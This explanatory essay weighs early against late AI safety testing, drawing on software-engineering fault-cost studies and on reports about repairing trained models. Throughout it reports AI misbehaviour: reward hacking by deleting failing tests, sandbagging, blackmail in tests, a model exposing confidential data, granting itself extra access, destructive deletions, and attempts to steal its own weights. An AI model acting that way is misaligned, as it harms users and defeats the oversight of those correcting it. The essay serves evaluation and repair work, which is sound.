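# How to divide AI safety testing between early and late stages of development

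## The stages of model development and the checks possible at each

AI safety testing means examining an AI model for properties that could lead to serious harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test for properties such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a habit of deceiving users. Testing takes place over months because the model keeps changing during development, and each stage offers something different to examine.

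A safety team of ten people might have two million dollars for computing time and outside experts, and ninety working days until a new model's planned release. They could spend heavily on checking the data before training starts, test the model every few days while it learns, or save most of the money for the last three weeks and hire specialists to examine the version customers will get. Time spent on one of these leaves less for the others. The usual argument for starting early is an old claim from software engineering that faults are cheaper to fix when found early. The usual argument for waiting is fidelity, meaning how closely the tested system and the test conditions match those of real use. An unfinished model may not behave like the finished one.

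### From training data to everyday use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages follow the model's widening access to people and computers, which makes them suitable for decisions about containment. Planning a testing budget requires finer stages, because "research" covers several steps that produce very different things to test.

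Developers begin by gathering text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and building training environments for later use. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a piece of software, with an automatic grader that scores each attempt. No model exists yet, so developers can check only the text and the environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered to selected partners in April 2026, lists classification among the methods for filtering training data. Software sorts documents by content, and the developer can remove those it does not want. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, describes another check for teams that expect a large jump in ability. Such a team works out in advance how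 someone might misuse the model, and may recommend changes to the training data.

During pretraining, the developer saves checkpoints, which it can test or train further. A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment of training. The natural check at this stage is a quick measurement of general ability, such as scores on standard question sets or perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. The team compares the results with those of earlier models to see whether the new one is becoming much more capable. These results provide little information about how the model behaves. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they can also be misleading about ability, because a benchmark may not be informative until fine-tuning has taught the model how to respond to a question.

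Post-training, the later stages of development, shapes a model's behaviour through examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Each attempt produces a transcript, and these transcripts are the most plentiful record of a new model's behaviour. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of them from the training of Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each one and rated how surprising or worrying the behaviour was, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during the run. They looked mainly for unexpected actions and for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by deleting a failing software test instead of fixing the bug.

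The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, usually before the public has access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and allows for many types and degrees. At OpenAI, an internally deployed model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure, according to a Japanese news account of the company's safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The obvious check at this stage is to test the model before allowing wider internal use. Anthropic introduced this check for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, it kept the first deployable version out of its agentic tools, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, and gave access only to a small group of testers.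 Staff from three teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real prompts from the company's own coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. With earlier models, internal use had begun as soon as staff judged a snapshot ready based on the tests run during training.

Training continues after that gate. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and adjusted the training several times before publishing the system card on 7 April. The result of this later training is the near-final model, which is the checkpoint, with its tools and safeguards, that the developer expects to release, or something very close to it. Expert time is most useful on this version. In a typical check, the team tests whether the model removes an obstacle that currently keeps an amateur from causing a catastrophe.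 If specialists think that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most would-be makers of biological weapons, the team tests whether the model can supply that skill. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment and says it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings look bad.

Release can be gradual too. A developer may begin with outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, or with trusted partners and a low limit on requests. This limited release tests how the whole product holds up among people who did not build it. After full release, monitoring is the only check left. OpenAI combines AI agents with human reviewers to search for users who are misusing its models and for cases where a model itself has misbehaved. 日本時事新聞 notes that searching after the fact lets investigators combine evidence from several accounts.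 Monitoring has the highest possible fidelity because it examines real behaviour under real conditions, but it finds faults only after they have reached someone.

### Ability, tendency and protection

Checks also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, while an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose a model is working inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Testers could evaluate its capability by ordering it to break out and seeing whether it succeeds. They could evaluate its alignment by giving it an ordinary task that would go faster outside the sandbox, saying nothing about escaping, and watching whether it tries to leave. A model could pass either of these tests and fail the other.

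Capability evaluations underestimate a model when testers don't elicit its best performance. This can happen when a model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because it will refuse the tester's requests too, and a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. Developers therefore keep variants without that training. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version with no safeguards for some of its tests on catastrophic risks, but most of the results in the system card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place.

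Alignment evaluations have to cover a wider range of behaviour, since a model can behave badly in many ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the methods into static evaluations, which measure known risks; the study of behaviour during training and deployment; and adversarial auditing, a stress test in which the auditor actively searches for problems. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview covered, among other things, hidden goals, flattery of users, deceptive use of the model's written reasoning and willingness to undermine safeguards.

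Safeguard tests examine the protections around a dangerous ability rather than the ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers measures in the model, such as training it to refuse, and measures in the surrounding system, such as user monitoring and classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the whole system. OpenAI automates part of this work, according to 日本時事新聞, with an in-house system that tries attacks on its most advanced models before release. A team can test refusals fairly early in post-training, but it can test a classifier only after someone has built it, so tests of complete safeguards tend to come late.

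### Early or late, cheap or expensive

Developers can decide when to run a check separately from how much to spend on it. Discussions of testing often equate early checks with cheap ones and late checks with thorough ones. Many early checks are quick and automatic, and many late ones need experts, but a developer can also use experts early and run automatic checks late.

Testers can run automated tests on an early checkpoint and, once the tests are written, repeat them on later checkpoints with little more than computing time. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, ran such tests on an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with the company's permission, and compared the results with those of another Opus 4 checkpoint. Some of the tests gave the model a goal, such as advancing renewable energy, without further urging it to pursue that goal. Another gave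 it no goal and measured sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

At the same early stage, a developer can also commission a far more expensive check, an in-depth assessment of the training run by outsiders, which Apollo Research proposes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The assessors would examine the intermediate checkpoints, the training data and environments, and the transcripts of the model's attempts. They would also examine what the developer's staff noticed going wrong at each point and whether they repaired a grader, added data or branched off from an earlier checkpoint. This requires specialists and access to some of the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and the arrangements alone are expensive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including Apollo, assess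 alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods. Developers may also come to require extensive early work of themselves. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

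Late checks vary as widely as early ones in the resources they need. For its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an AI investigator invents users, supplies tools with simulated results, and can rewind the conversation to try another line. A second model then scores the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. People had to write most of the scenarios and still read a share of the transcripts, but each additional audit takes few resources for the amount of behaviour it covers. Anthropic also runs this audit regularly during training, so it can serve as an early or a late check.

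The last check is a human trial of the final model. Researchers recruit novices, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources such as a search engine, set everyone the same demanding task, and compare how far each group gets. The difference is the model's uplift. Anthropic reports two such trials for Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. The Frontier Model Forum describes these studies as extremely resource-intensive, whereas it estimates that comparisons on automated benchmarks take days. It doubts that human trials are feasible, or even insightful, for every model, and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk from models of a given strength.

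Testing takes money, staff time and calendar days, and a team can't freely trade one for another. The release has to wait while a test of the near-final model runs, so even an audit that costs little money can cause a long delay. Apollo Research expects that assessments during the training run would need a great deal of expert attention but should not delay the release, because they can proceed alongside training.

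### What the team would need to know

Four quantities decide how the ten people should spend their ninety days, and a fairly simple calculation can combine them.

The time and money that the check takes are the easiest to find out. They include computing, salaries, delay and the hours that staff lose to false alarms. These amounts are not always small. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from August 2026, reports that safety monitoring at OpenAI requires 20 percent more computing during development. Anthropic reports that the full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

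The detection rate is the probability that a check finds a fault that is present. A check with a rate of 80 percent would, on average, find the fault in eight of every ten models that had it. A check's detection rate depends on the fault. A biology benchmark may be excellent at detecting dangerous knowledge but useless for detecting deceit. The rate can also depend on when the check is run, because some faults have not yet formed in an early checkpoint and others may have become harder to detect by the end of development.

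Retraining may be only part of the time and work needed to fix a fault once it is found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in new ways. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

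An escape is a fault that passes every check and reaches real use. Its cost is the hardest of the four to estimate because it includes harm to people outside the company as well as the developer's urgent repairs. Much depends on how widely the model has been distributed. If twenty employees are using it, the developer can switch it off within the hour. Once the developer has published the weights, however, anyone may have a copy, and the developer cannot fix the copies already made.

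## Whether software faults cost more to fix when found late

The claim that software faults cost more to fix when found late goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace company TRW. He published it in 1976, and its best-known version appears in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. If the claim were true and also applied to AI models, developers would have a strong reason to test early, even if the early tests were less accurate.

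Boehm had in mind projects done in phases, where a team writes down what the customer needs (the requirements), designs the system, writes the code, tests it, lets the customer test it and puts it into operation. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, attributed the rising cost to rework, because a late fix means redoing and retesting a large stock of design, code, documentation and training material built on the mistake. Suppose a shop needs prices in several currencies, but the requirements mention only one. While the team is still writing requirements, it can fix this by adding a sentence. Once the code exists, the team may have to change the database, every screen that shows a price, the tests and the manual. Boehm added that on large projects people make most of their mistakes before coding begins, which leaves plenty of time for the cost of fixing them to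 rise.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the ratios that later writers took from Boehm's 1981 book. A requirements fault that costs 1 unit to fix during the requirements phase costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm's data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, and he drew a separate, flatter line for smaller projects. The published ratios vary. One version of the chart rises about 40-fold by acceptance testing, and another rises 100-fold before delivery for the larger projects. The software writer Steve McConnell (2001) reported that the highest ratio he had seen in print was from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, which said that fixing a requirements fault in the field costs 50 to 200 times as much as fixing it near its origin.

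Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. For small, noncritical systems, they thought the ratio was closer to 5 to 1. They also thought good architecture could greatly reduce the ratio even on large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules. Their example was a million-line missile-defence system, on which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests, according to Menzies and colleagues.

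### The IBM study that nobody can find

The most widely copied figures put the relative cost of fixing a fault at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Articles commonly credit them to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *Rubric*, a note published online, the software consultant Laurent Bossavit traced them to a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman, who had cited course notes from the institute dated 1981. The institute was a training programme inside IBM and did not do research. Any project data behind the notes must date from 1981 or earlier, possibly from as early as 1967.

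In a companion note, also titled *Rubric*, Bossavit traced how the citation changed. A 2003 article on computer security turned the "course notes" into a "monograph" and left out Pressman. A 2006 web article stated that the institute "has reported" the figures, but garbled them to say that a fault found after release was up to 100 times as expensive as one found in maintenance, although maintenance happens after release. Bossavit searched for that phrase and found it on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly articles, so at least some academics had copied the claim without thinking about it.

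Hillel Wayne, a consultant, concluded in his newsletter Computer Things that the study does not exist and that the chart is, as far as anybody knows, made up. Bossavit's findings support the slightly weaker conclusion that nobody has found a study, but an IBM instructor may have taken the numbers from real projects.

Boehm's own curve is better supported, because it began with data from real projects. Menzies and colleagues searched the literature and found nine sources of evidence based on project data, four of which were the ones in Boehm's 1981 book. They could no longer obtain the underlying data for most of these sources. The old results also did not all agree. In a 1998 report on more than 66,000 faults at Hughes Aircraft, costs did not grow exponentially and sometimes fell from one phase to the next. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early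 in a project and 1.5 hours late. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?*, Bossavit found in his book on software folklore that Boehm had misrepresented some of the studies he cited, including one in which early fixes cost twice as much as late ones.

Collecting weak figures in a table can make them look stronger. A 2004 NASA paper listed nine sets of ratios as the results of "studies". Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's rested on real data from multiple projects. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and another extrapolated from the fault counts of a single project. *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, by Daniel Berry of the University of Waterloo, uses the same nine rows. It takes their median, a factor of 10 for requirements faults found during coding, and applies it to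 code written by language models, although much of that factor comes from invented examples. Using early reports that about a quarter of ChatGPT's code was wrong, Berry calculates that correcting it would cost 2.5 times as much as writing the code by hand.

None of this proves that late fixes are cheap. Olwen Morgan (2018) objected in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, that "not proven" does not mean "not true". Morgan added that good evidence is scarce in software partly because controlled trials are difficult and expensive.

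### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on newer data. Two of the four worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which teaches the Team Software Process method. Teams that use it plan their work in detail, check their own work against personal checklists, inspect one another's work, and send their records to the institute. The researchers started with 212 projects that ended between 2006 and 2014 and dropped 41 that had too few recorded faults, leaving 171. Most were in the United States and Mexico. They included banking systems, consumer applications, engineering tools and medical devices. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code.

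Developers timed their work to the minute and subtracted interruptions. For each fault, they recorded the phases in which it was introduced and removed. Mistakes that a programmer corrected while still writing the code did not count. The researchers estimated the time per fault by dividing the total time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed. If three people spent half an hour on a design review and removed nine faults, each fault took ten minutes. This includes noticing the fault, preparing the fix and checking it. The researchers acknowledge that this method can exaggerate the time per fault when a long test turns up only a few. That bias should have made late faults look slower to fix, and so favoured Boehm's curve.

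The median times, in minutes per fault, were nevertheless similar. The table shows the first check for which Menzies and colleagues had at least 30 examples, followed by three kinds of test. Unit testing covers single pieces of code, integration testing covers those pieces combined with other people's code, and system testing covers the whole product.

| Phase in which the fault arose | First check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
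|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant increase was the threefold rise for planning faults that lasted until unit testing. Even the slow repairs did not show a steep increase. For requirements faults, nine in ten repairs took up to 42 minutes at the first review and up to 126 minutes in system testing, which is also a threefold rise.

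In all four groups with figures for integration testing, faults took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long to fix there as at the first check. Times within each phase varied so much that chance could explain increases of this size, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the times were equal. The data are consistent with no increase or a modest one, and very hard to reconcile with a 50-fold increase.

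There are good reasons not to apply this result everywhere. Every team had chosen a disciplined process designed to remove risk early, and the teams had removed 44 percent of the faults before coding began. The curve may be flat partly because these teams already did what Boehm recommended, and a careless team might face a steeper one. The projects were mostly small, the analysis did not separate severe faults from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. The records also stop at delivery, after which Boehm and Basili expected the largest costs. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported much of the rise before delivery, so it should have been visible in the data from these projects. They think the steep curve may still occur in very large or architecturally complex systems.

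Greg Wilson had taught the curve for more than twenty years before their paper changed his mind. He then checked the four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned and found the exponential version in all of them (Wilson, 2021, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*).

Derek Jones's blog post *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, on The Shape of Code, plots the repair times of 7,000 faults from a single large safety-critical project against the number of phases between each mistake and its discovery. Repair time rose roughly with the square root of that number, so a fault found after four phases would take about twice as long to fix as one found after one phase, and a fault found after nine would take about three times as long. Jones had to treat every phase as an equal step, and he thinks a more careful model might change the shape of the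 curve but probably not its upward direction. Many of the fixes took less than five minutes because the project recorded even tiny mistakes.

Jones also objects that the usual argument leaves out the cost of finding faults. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document closely but happy to try out a running program, which makes the later check cheaper and probably better. An early check saves money only if it reduces repair costs by more than it adds to detection costs. If the cost of repairing a fault only doubles over a whole project, the saving may be small.

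Other recent figures are higher. Berry lists a 2016 study in which fixing a requirements fault during testing cost 6.7 times as much as fixing it immediately, and a 2017 study in which the median ratio reached 27. The increase evidently depends on the kind of system and fault. For a small, well-run project, a planner could defend a factor of one to three for repairs before delivery. Using a factor of 100 for any project would require evidence from that project.

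Kent Beck built a method called extreme programming on the idea that the cost of changing software might rise only slowly over time. If so, according to the passages from Beck's 1999 book quoted in O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, a team should build only what it needs now and make its decisions as late as possible, when it knows more. Beck accepted that a steep cost curve would make his method impossible, so he and Boehm disagreed about the curve's shape but agreed about what followed from it. Likewise, if a repair will cost about the same next month as today, a team can wait for a more informative test.

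### Repair, search and damage

The estimates differ so widely partly because "cost to fix" can mean several things. Menzies and colleagues note that the older sources variously measured calendar time, effort and price. Three separate quantities underlie these measures: the effort of repairing the fault, the effort of locating its cause, and the damage the fault does before anyone repairs it.

The evidence for a steep rise in cost is weakest for the repair itself, at least before delivery. After delivery, the developer must also get the repair to users, so the same correction could be almost free in one product and very expensive in another, depending on how the product reaches them. Jones notes that if a device has no suitable connection to the outside world, the customer may have to post it back or an engineer may have to visit. Facebook could put a fix on its website several times a day,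 but it released its phone apps weekly, and some people did not install the new version.

The cause of a fault probably does get harder to locate with time, although the evidence is mostly engineers' reports of their experience. Menzies and colleagues timed the search and the repair together, so their results cannot separate the two. Some faults are hard to locate whenever they appear. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) discusses errors in concurrent programs, where several parts run at once and the result can depend on which happens to finish first. Such errors are difficult even to reproduce. If a check is made straight after a change, the engineer needs to search only that change, whereas six months later thousands of other changes could be responsible.

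The damage from a fault can cost far more than either kind of effort. McConnell gives the example of two failures in the American space programme in 1999, in which undetected software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could not be repaired because the spacecraft were already deployed. Boehm and Basili describe a more ordinary case, a commercial billing system whose faults cause lost sales, wasted staff time, lawsuits and lost customers. These losses can equal the whole cost of developing and maintaining the software. A few faults can cause most of the damage. In the failure history of nine large IBM products, about 0.3 percent of the faults caused about 90 percent of the downtime.

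These losses are a strong reason to find faults before anyone relies on the system, but a much weaker reason to find them in the first month of a project rather than the last. A fault that testers catch the day before delivery has done customers no more harm than one they caught during design. If a late check is better at finding the rare disastrous faults, the possible damage is a reason to spend more on it.

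### Why engineers act on early reports

The strongest evidence for early checks comes from how people respond to the results. Facebook built a tool called Infer that performs static analysis, meaning it examines a program's code for faults without running it. At first, the company ran Infer every night on the entire code of its Android app. The tool's developers picked 20 to 30 problems from the results and assigned each one to the engineer who seemed best able to fix it. The engineers fixed almost none of them, even though the developers believed that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms.

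The team then set Infer to run whenever an engineer submitted a change for code review, when colleagues read new code before it is added to the main program. Infer posted its findings alongside the reviewers' comments, usually within about 15 minutes. The analysis and the rate of false alarms did not change, but engineers now fixed more than 70 percent of the reported problems.

Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. The first is that an engineer who gets a report about old code has to stop the current task and recall how the old code works, whereas during review the code is still fresh in mind. The second is that a report during review is more likely to reach the right person, because the engineer who wrote the change is still working on it, while whoever wrote the old code may have moved to other work or left the company. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings that arrive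 after code has joined the main program typically go into a task list, where one engineer may have hundreds waiting and can miss an important warning among trivial ones. Engineers may also spend hours on a warning that turns out to be noise.

This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and the two sets of reports differed in scope. The nightly run covered all the code, including parts that had been working for years, while the reports during review covered only new problems. An engineer might reasonably ignore a theoretical fault in code that had never caused trouble. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not a jump from almost nothing to 70 percent.

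"Early" here means soon after a change, which can come at any point in a project. An engineer who changes the code a week before release benefits as much from an immediate check as one who changes it in the first month. This argument supports frequent checks throughout development, and it would hold even if repair costs never rose.

Older evidence also suggests that some early checks save more effort than they take. Boehm cites a fairly well-controlled study at IBM in which programmers inspected designs and code before testing. The inspections took time but reduced total programmer time during the coding phase by 23 percent, and faults in operation fell by 38 percent. On a TRW project with 186 modules, an automatic consistency checker found more than 50 significant mismatches between parts of the design for less than 30 dollars of computer time. A check that cheap is justified even if faults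 don't cost more to fix later.

### Many small tests and a few large ones

Most software teams already divide their testing between cheap and expensive checks, an arrangement engineers call the test pyramid. Unit tests form the wide base, and a team may have thousands of them. A smaller number of integration tests sit above them, and a few tests of the whole system sit at the top. These system tests use the product as a customer would, for instance by logging in, choosing a book and paying for it.

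The shape follows from how long each kind of test takes to run and how hard its failures are to interpret. A unit test often takes a fraction of a second, so an engineer can run a large set after every change, and a failure points to a few lines of code. A whole-system test may take minutes. It can fail because of a slow network rather than a fault in the program, and when it finds a real fault, the cause could be almost anywhere.

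Engineers keep the few large tests because parts that work separately can fail together. If a shop's checkout page sends prices in cents but the payment service expects dollars, both can pass their own tests and the shop will still charge customers a hundred times too much. Boehm found that the main design errors in one large TRW project were of this kind, arising in the code's interactions with the database, the attached devices and the users. Jones also notes that some coding mistakes appear only in integration testing.

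Even a very good early check misses some faults. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, examines code changes during review. It has found 43.3 percent of severe security faults, more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers, but other methods together found more than half. Boehm and Basili report that reviews by colleagues catch a median of about 60 percent of faults, with a range of 31 to 93 percent across studies, and that running the program is better at exposing some kinds, such as concurrency errors. They concluded that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of fault, but they could not tell how much the methods overlap. They warned that a company using several methods might be paying to remove the same faults three times.

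## What it costs to repair a trained model

Developers usually repair a trained model by training it again, in whole or in part, or by changing the system around it. They can't fix the lines that cause a fault, as a programmer would in ordinary software, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that training adjusted together. The possible repairs differ enormously in cost, and Boehm's curve, which concerns rework on code and documents, doesn't show which one a fault found late will require.

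### Five possible repairs

The most thorough repair is to change the training data and train again from the start. This discards everything the model learned, not just what it learned from the bad data, and the developer pays for the whole stage again.

A developer can save part of that cost by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. Apollo Research gives the example of reward hacking so severe that it interferes with teaching the model useful skills. The developer fixes the grader that the model was exploiting, then reruns training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. This works only if the developer kept a suitable checkpoint and knows roughly when the problem began.

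Further training on corrective examples is usually much cheaper, because the model keeps what it has learned. Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, explains when the company thinks this is appropriate. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, staff add data that teaches it better answers. If it has learned to cheat on a task, they correct the reward or the environment. For subtler faults, such as some Claude models' willingness to blackmail people in tests, they first try to understand the cause. The remedies for blackmail took several months to develop. Anthropic has deliberately left a few faults alone, including a tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders unprompted, because it has not done that work.

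The developer can also leave the model as it is and add safeguards around it. During internal use, Mythos Preview very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to a staff member. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.0002 percent of the model's responses and added classifiers and controls on a proxy, a server between the model and the internet. A developer can build such safeguards at any time, so starting late adds little work. However, the model still has the tendency, and the safeguards help only while it runs behind them.

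Finally, the developer can delay or cancel the release. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Withholding a model costs the company sales and does not repair it, and the company's own staff may keep using it.

### The price of going back

Suppose a stage of post-training takes 40 days and $10 million of computing time, spread evenly. When the stage is 30 percent complete, a broken grader starts rewarding the model for cheating. If a check finds the fault at 35 percent, the developer returns to the 30 percent checkpoint and loses 2 days and $500,000 of computing time. If nobody finds it until the end, returning to that checkpoint loses 28 days and $7 million.

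| Stage complete when the fault is found | Share of the stage lost | Days lost | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 2 | $0.5 million |
| 50% | 20% | 8 | $2 million |
| 75% | 45% | 18 | $4.5 million |
| 100% | 70% | 28 | $7 million |

The loss is the fraction of the stage between the fault's entry and its discovery, multiplied by the cost of the stage. Each further day of delay adds one day and $250,000, so the loss grows in proportion to the delay. If the cost instead doubled with every 5 percent of the stage, a repair at the end would cost about $4 billion.

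The repair at the end still costs 14 times as much as the repair at 35 percent, mostly because the earlier repair costs so little. The ratio doesn't show that costs grow exponentially. If a check had found the fault at 31 percent, the ratio would have been 70, even though the late repair would have cost the same. Amounts are therefore more useful for planning than ratios. Here, finding the fault at 35 percent instead of at the end saves $6.5 million and 26 days.

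This calculation assumes that the fault has a clear starting point. From talking to developers' staff, Apollo Research has the impression that they trace almost every failure to a fairly localised cause, such as an obviously bad dataset or a broken reward model. It worries that teams have an incentive to reach that conclusion. If the fault came from slight pressure across hundreds of environments, the 30 percent checkpoint would already contain some of it, and the developer might have to repeat the stage from the beginning. A fault that entered during pretraining costs even more to repair, because the developer has to repeat the rest of pretraining and all the post-training done since.

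A short round of corrective training at the end, or a patch, could make the delay almost harmless. Suppose a patch costs $200,000 and the developer goes back only if it fails. If patches work 90 percent of the time, a late repair costs an average of $200,000 plus a tenth of $7 million, or $900,000. If they work half the time, the average is $3.7 million. To match the $500,000 cost of going back at 35 percent, a patch would have to work about 96 percent of the time. The developer must also be able to tell whether the patch worked, since one that only seems to succeed leaves the fault in the released model.

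### A repair with 120 examples

The best evidence that a trained model can be repaired with little effort comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers deliberately damaged GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In other experiments of this kind, models have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice.

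The researchers then trained the damaged model on correct answers. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with about 120 examples, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the damage, reduced them to 0.5 percent. The repair with secure code took about a fiftieth as many examples as causing the damage.

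One possible reason is that the bad code taught the model little that was new. OpenAI's researchers think a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pretraining text, including villains, and that training on bad code strengthens the villains. If so, a repair only has to weaken them again. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in four open-weight models. By adjusting single features inside the models, they made well-behaved ones give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and restored damaged ones almost to normal.

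The OpenAI repair was incomplete. After 180 steps, some kinds of bad behaviour on a wider set of tests had not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data suppressed general misbehaviour better than it removed the habit of writing insecure code. The experiment was also an easy case, because the damage came from one brief round of training and the repair followed immediately. A developer might have to repair a fault that has been through weeks of further training. OpenAI's researchers claim only that this type of misalignment is easy to mitigate. They advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training, presumably because little training comes afterwards to correct its effects.

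### Repairs that did not reach agentic work

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat to repair models damaged by the same kind of insecure code. GPT-4o then passed the standard tests, but 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

Much more of the problem remained after repair in an Anthropic study from November 2025, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The models had learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline and had become misaligned in other ways as a result. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on agentic tests. That is the worst of several test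 results, but it is far too high for a developer to rely on this training as a repair.

The most likely explanation is that the corrective examples covered the wrong situations. Anthropic later reached this conclusion about the harmful behaviour, including blackmail, that its released models had shown in simulated agentic tasks. The vast majority of the data used to teach its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless was chat without tool use, which had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but found worrying behaviour in other simulated settings.

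Mythos Preview improved after a better-targeted patch. Once staff had begun using early versions, Anthropic added reinforcement-learning environments that penalised the model for giving itself extra access, deleting things destructively, forcing its way past obstacles or doing far more than the task required. Some started from transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving, to teach it to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Of the few dozen significant incidents Anthropic counted during internal use, nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. The final model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

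To check that this repair works, Anthropic keeps three things separate: the audits and monitoring that reveal a fault, a simple test that recreates the fault so that staff can try remedies, and the data used to train the remedy into the model. If staff trained on the audit itself, the model could learn to pass it without improving elsewhere. The new environments did not copy the internal settings where the incidents had happened, so any improvement in those settings must have carried over from different tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some independent support, because safety behaviour that models learned in its agentic tasks carried over to new tasks and to changes in the model's permissions. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from any one change.

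Preventing the fault during training may be more reliable than patching it afterwards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment in a simple public environment. Two changes to training reduced the misalignment. One was using environments that were harder to cheat in. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that cheating doesn't teach it to break rules in general. In the Anthropic study, according to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, but it did not prevent misalignment when Anthropic instead rewrote the prompts in stored transcripts and trained on those. A developer who discovers the cheating at the end may therefore have to go back to an earlier point in training to get the full benefit.

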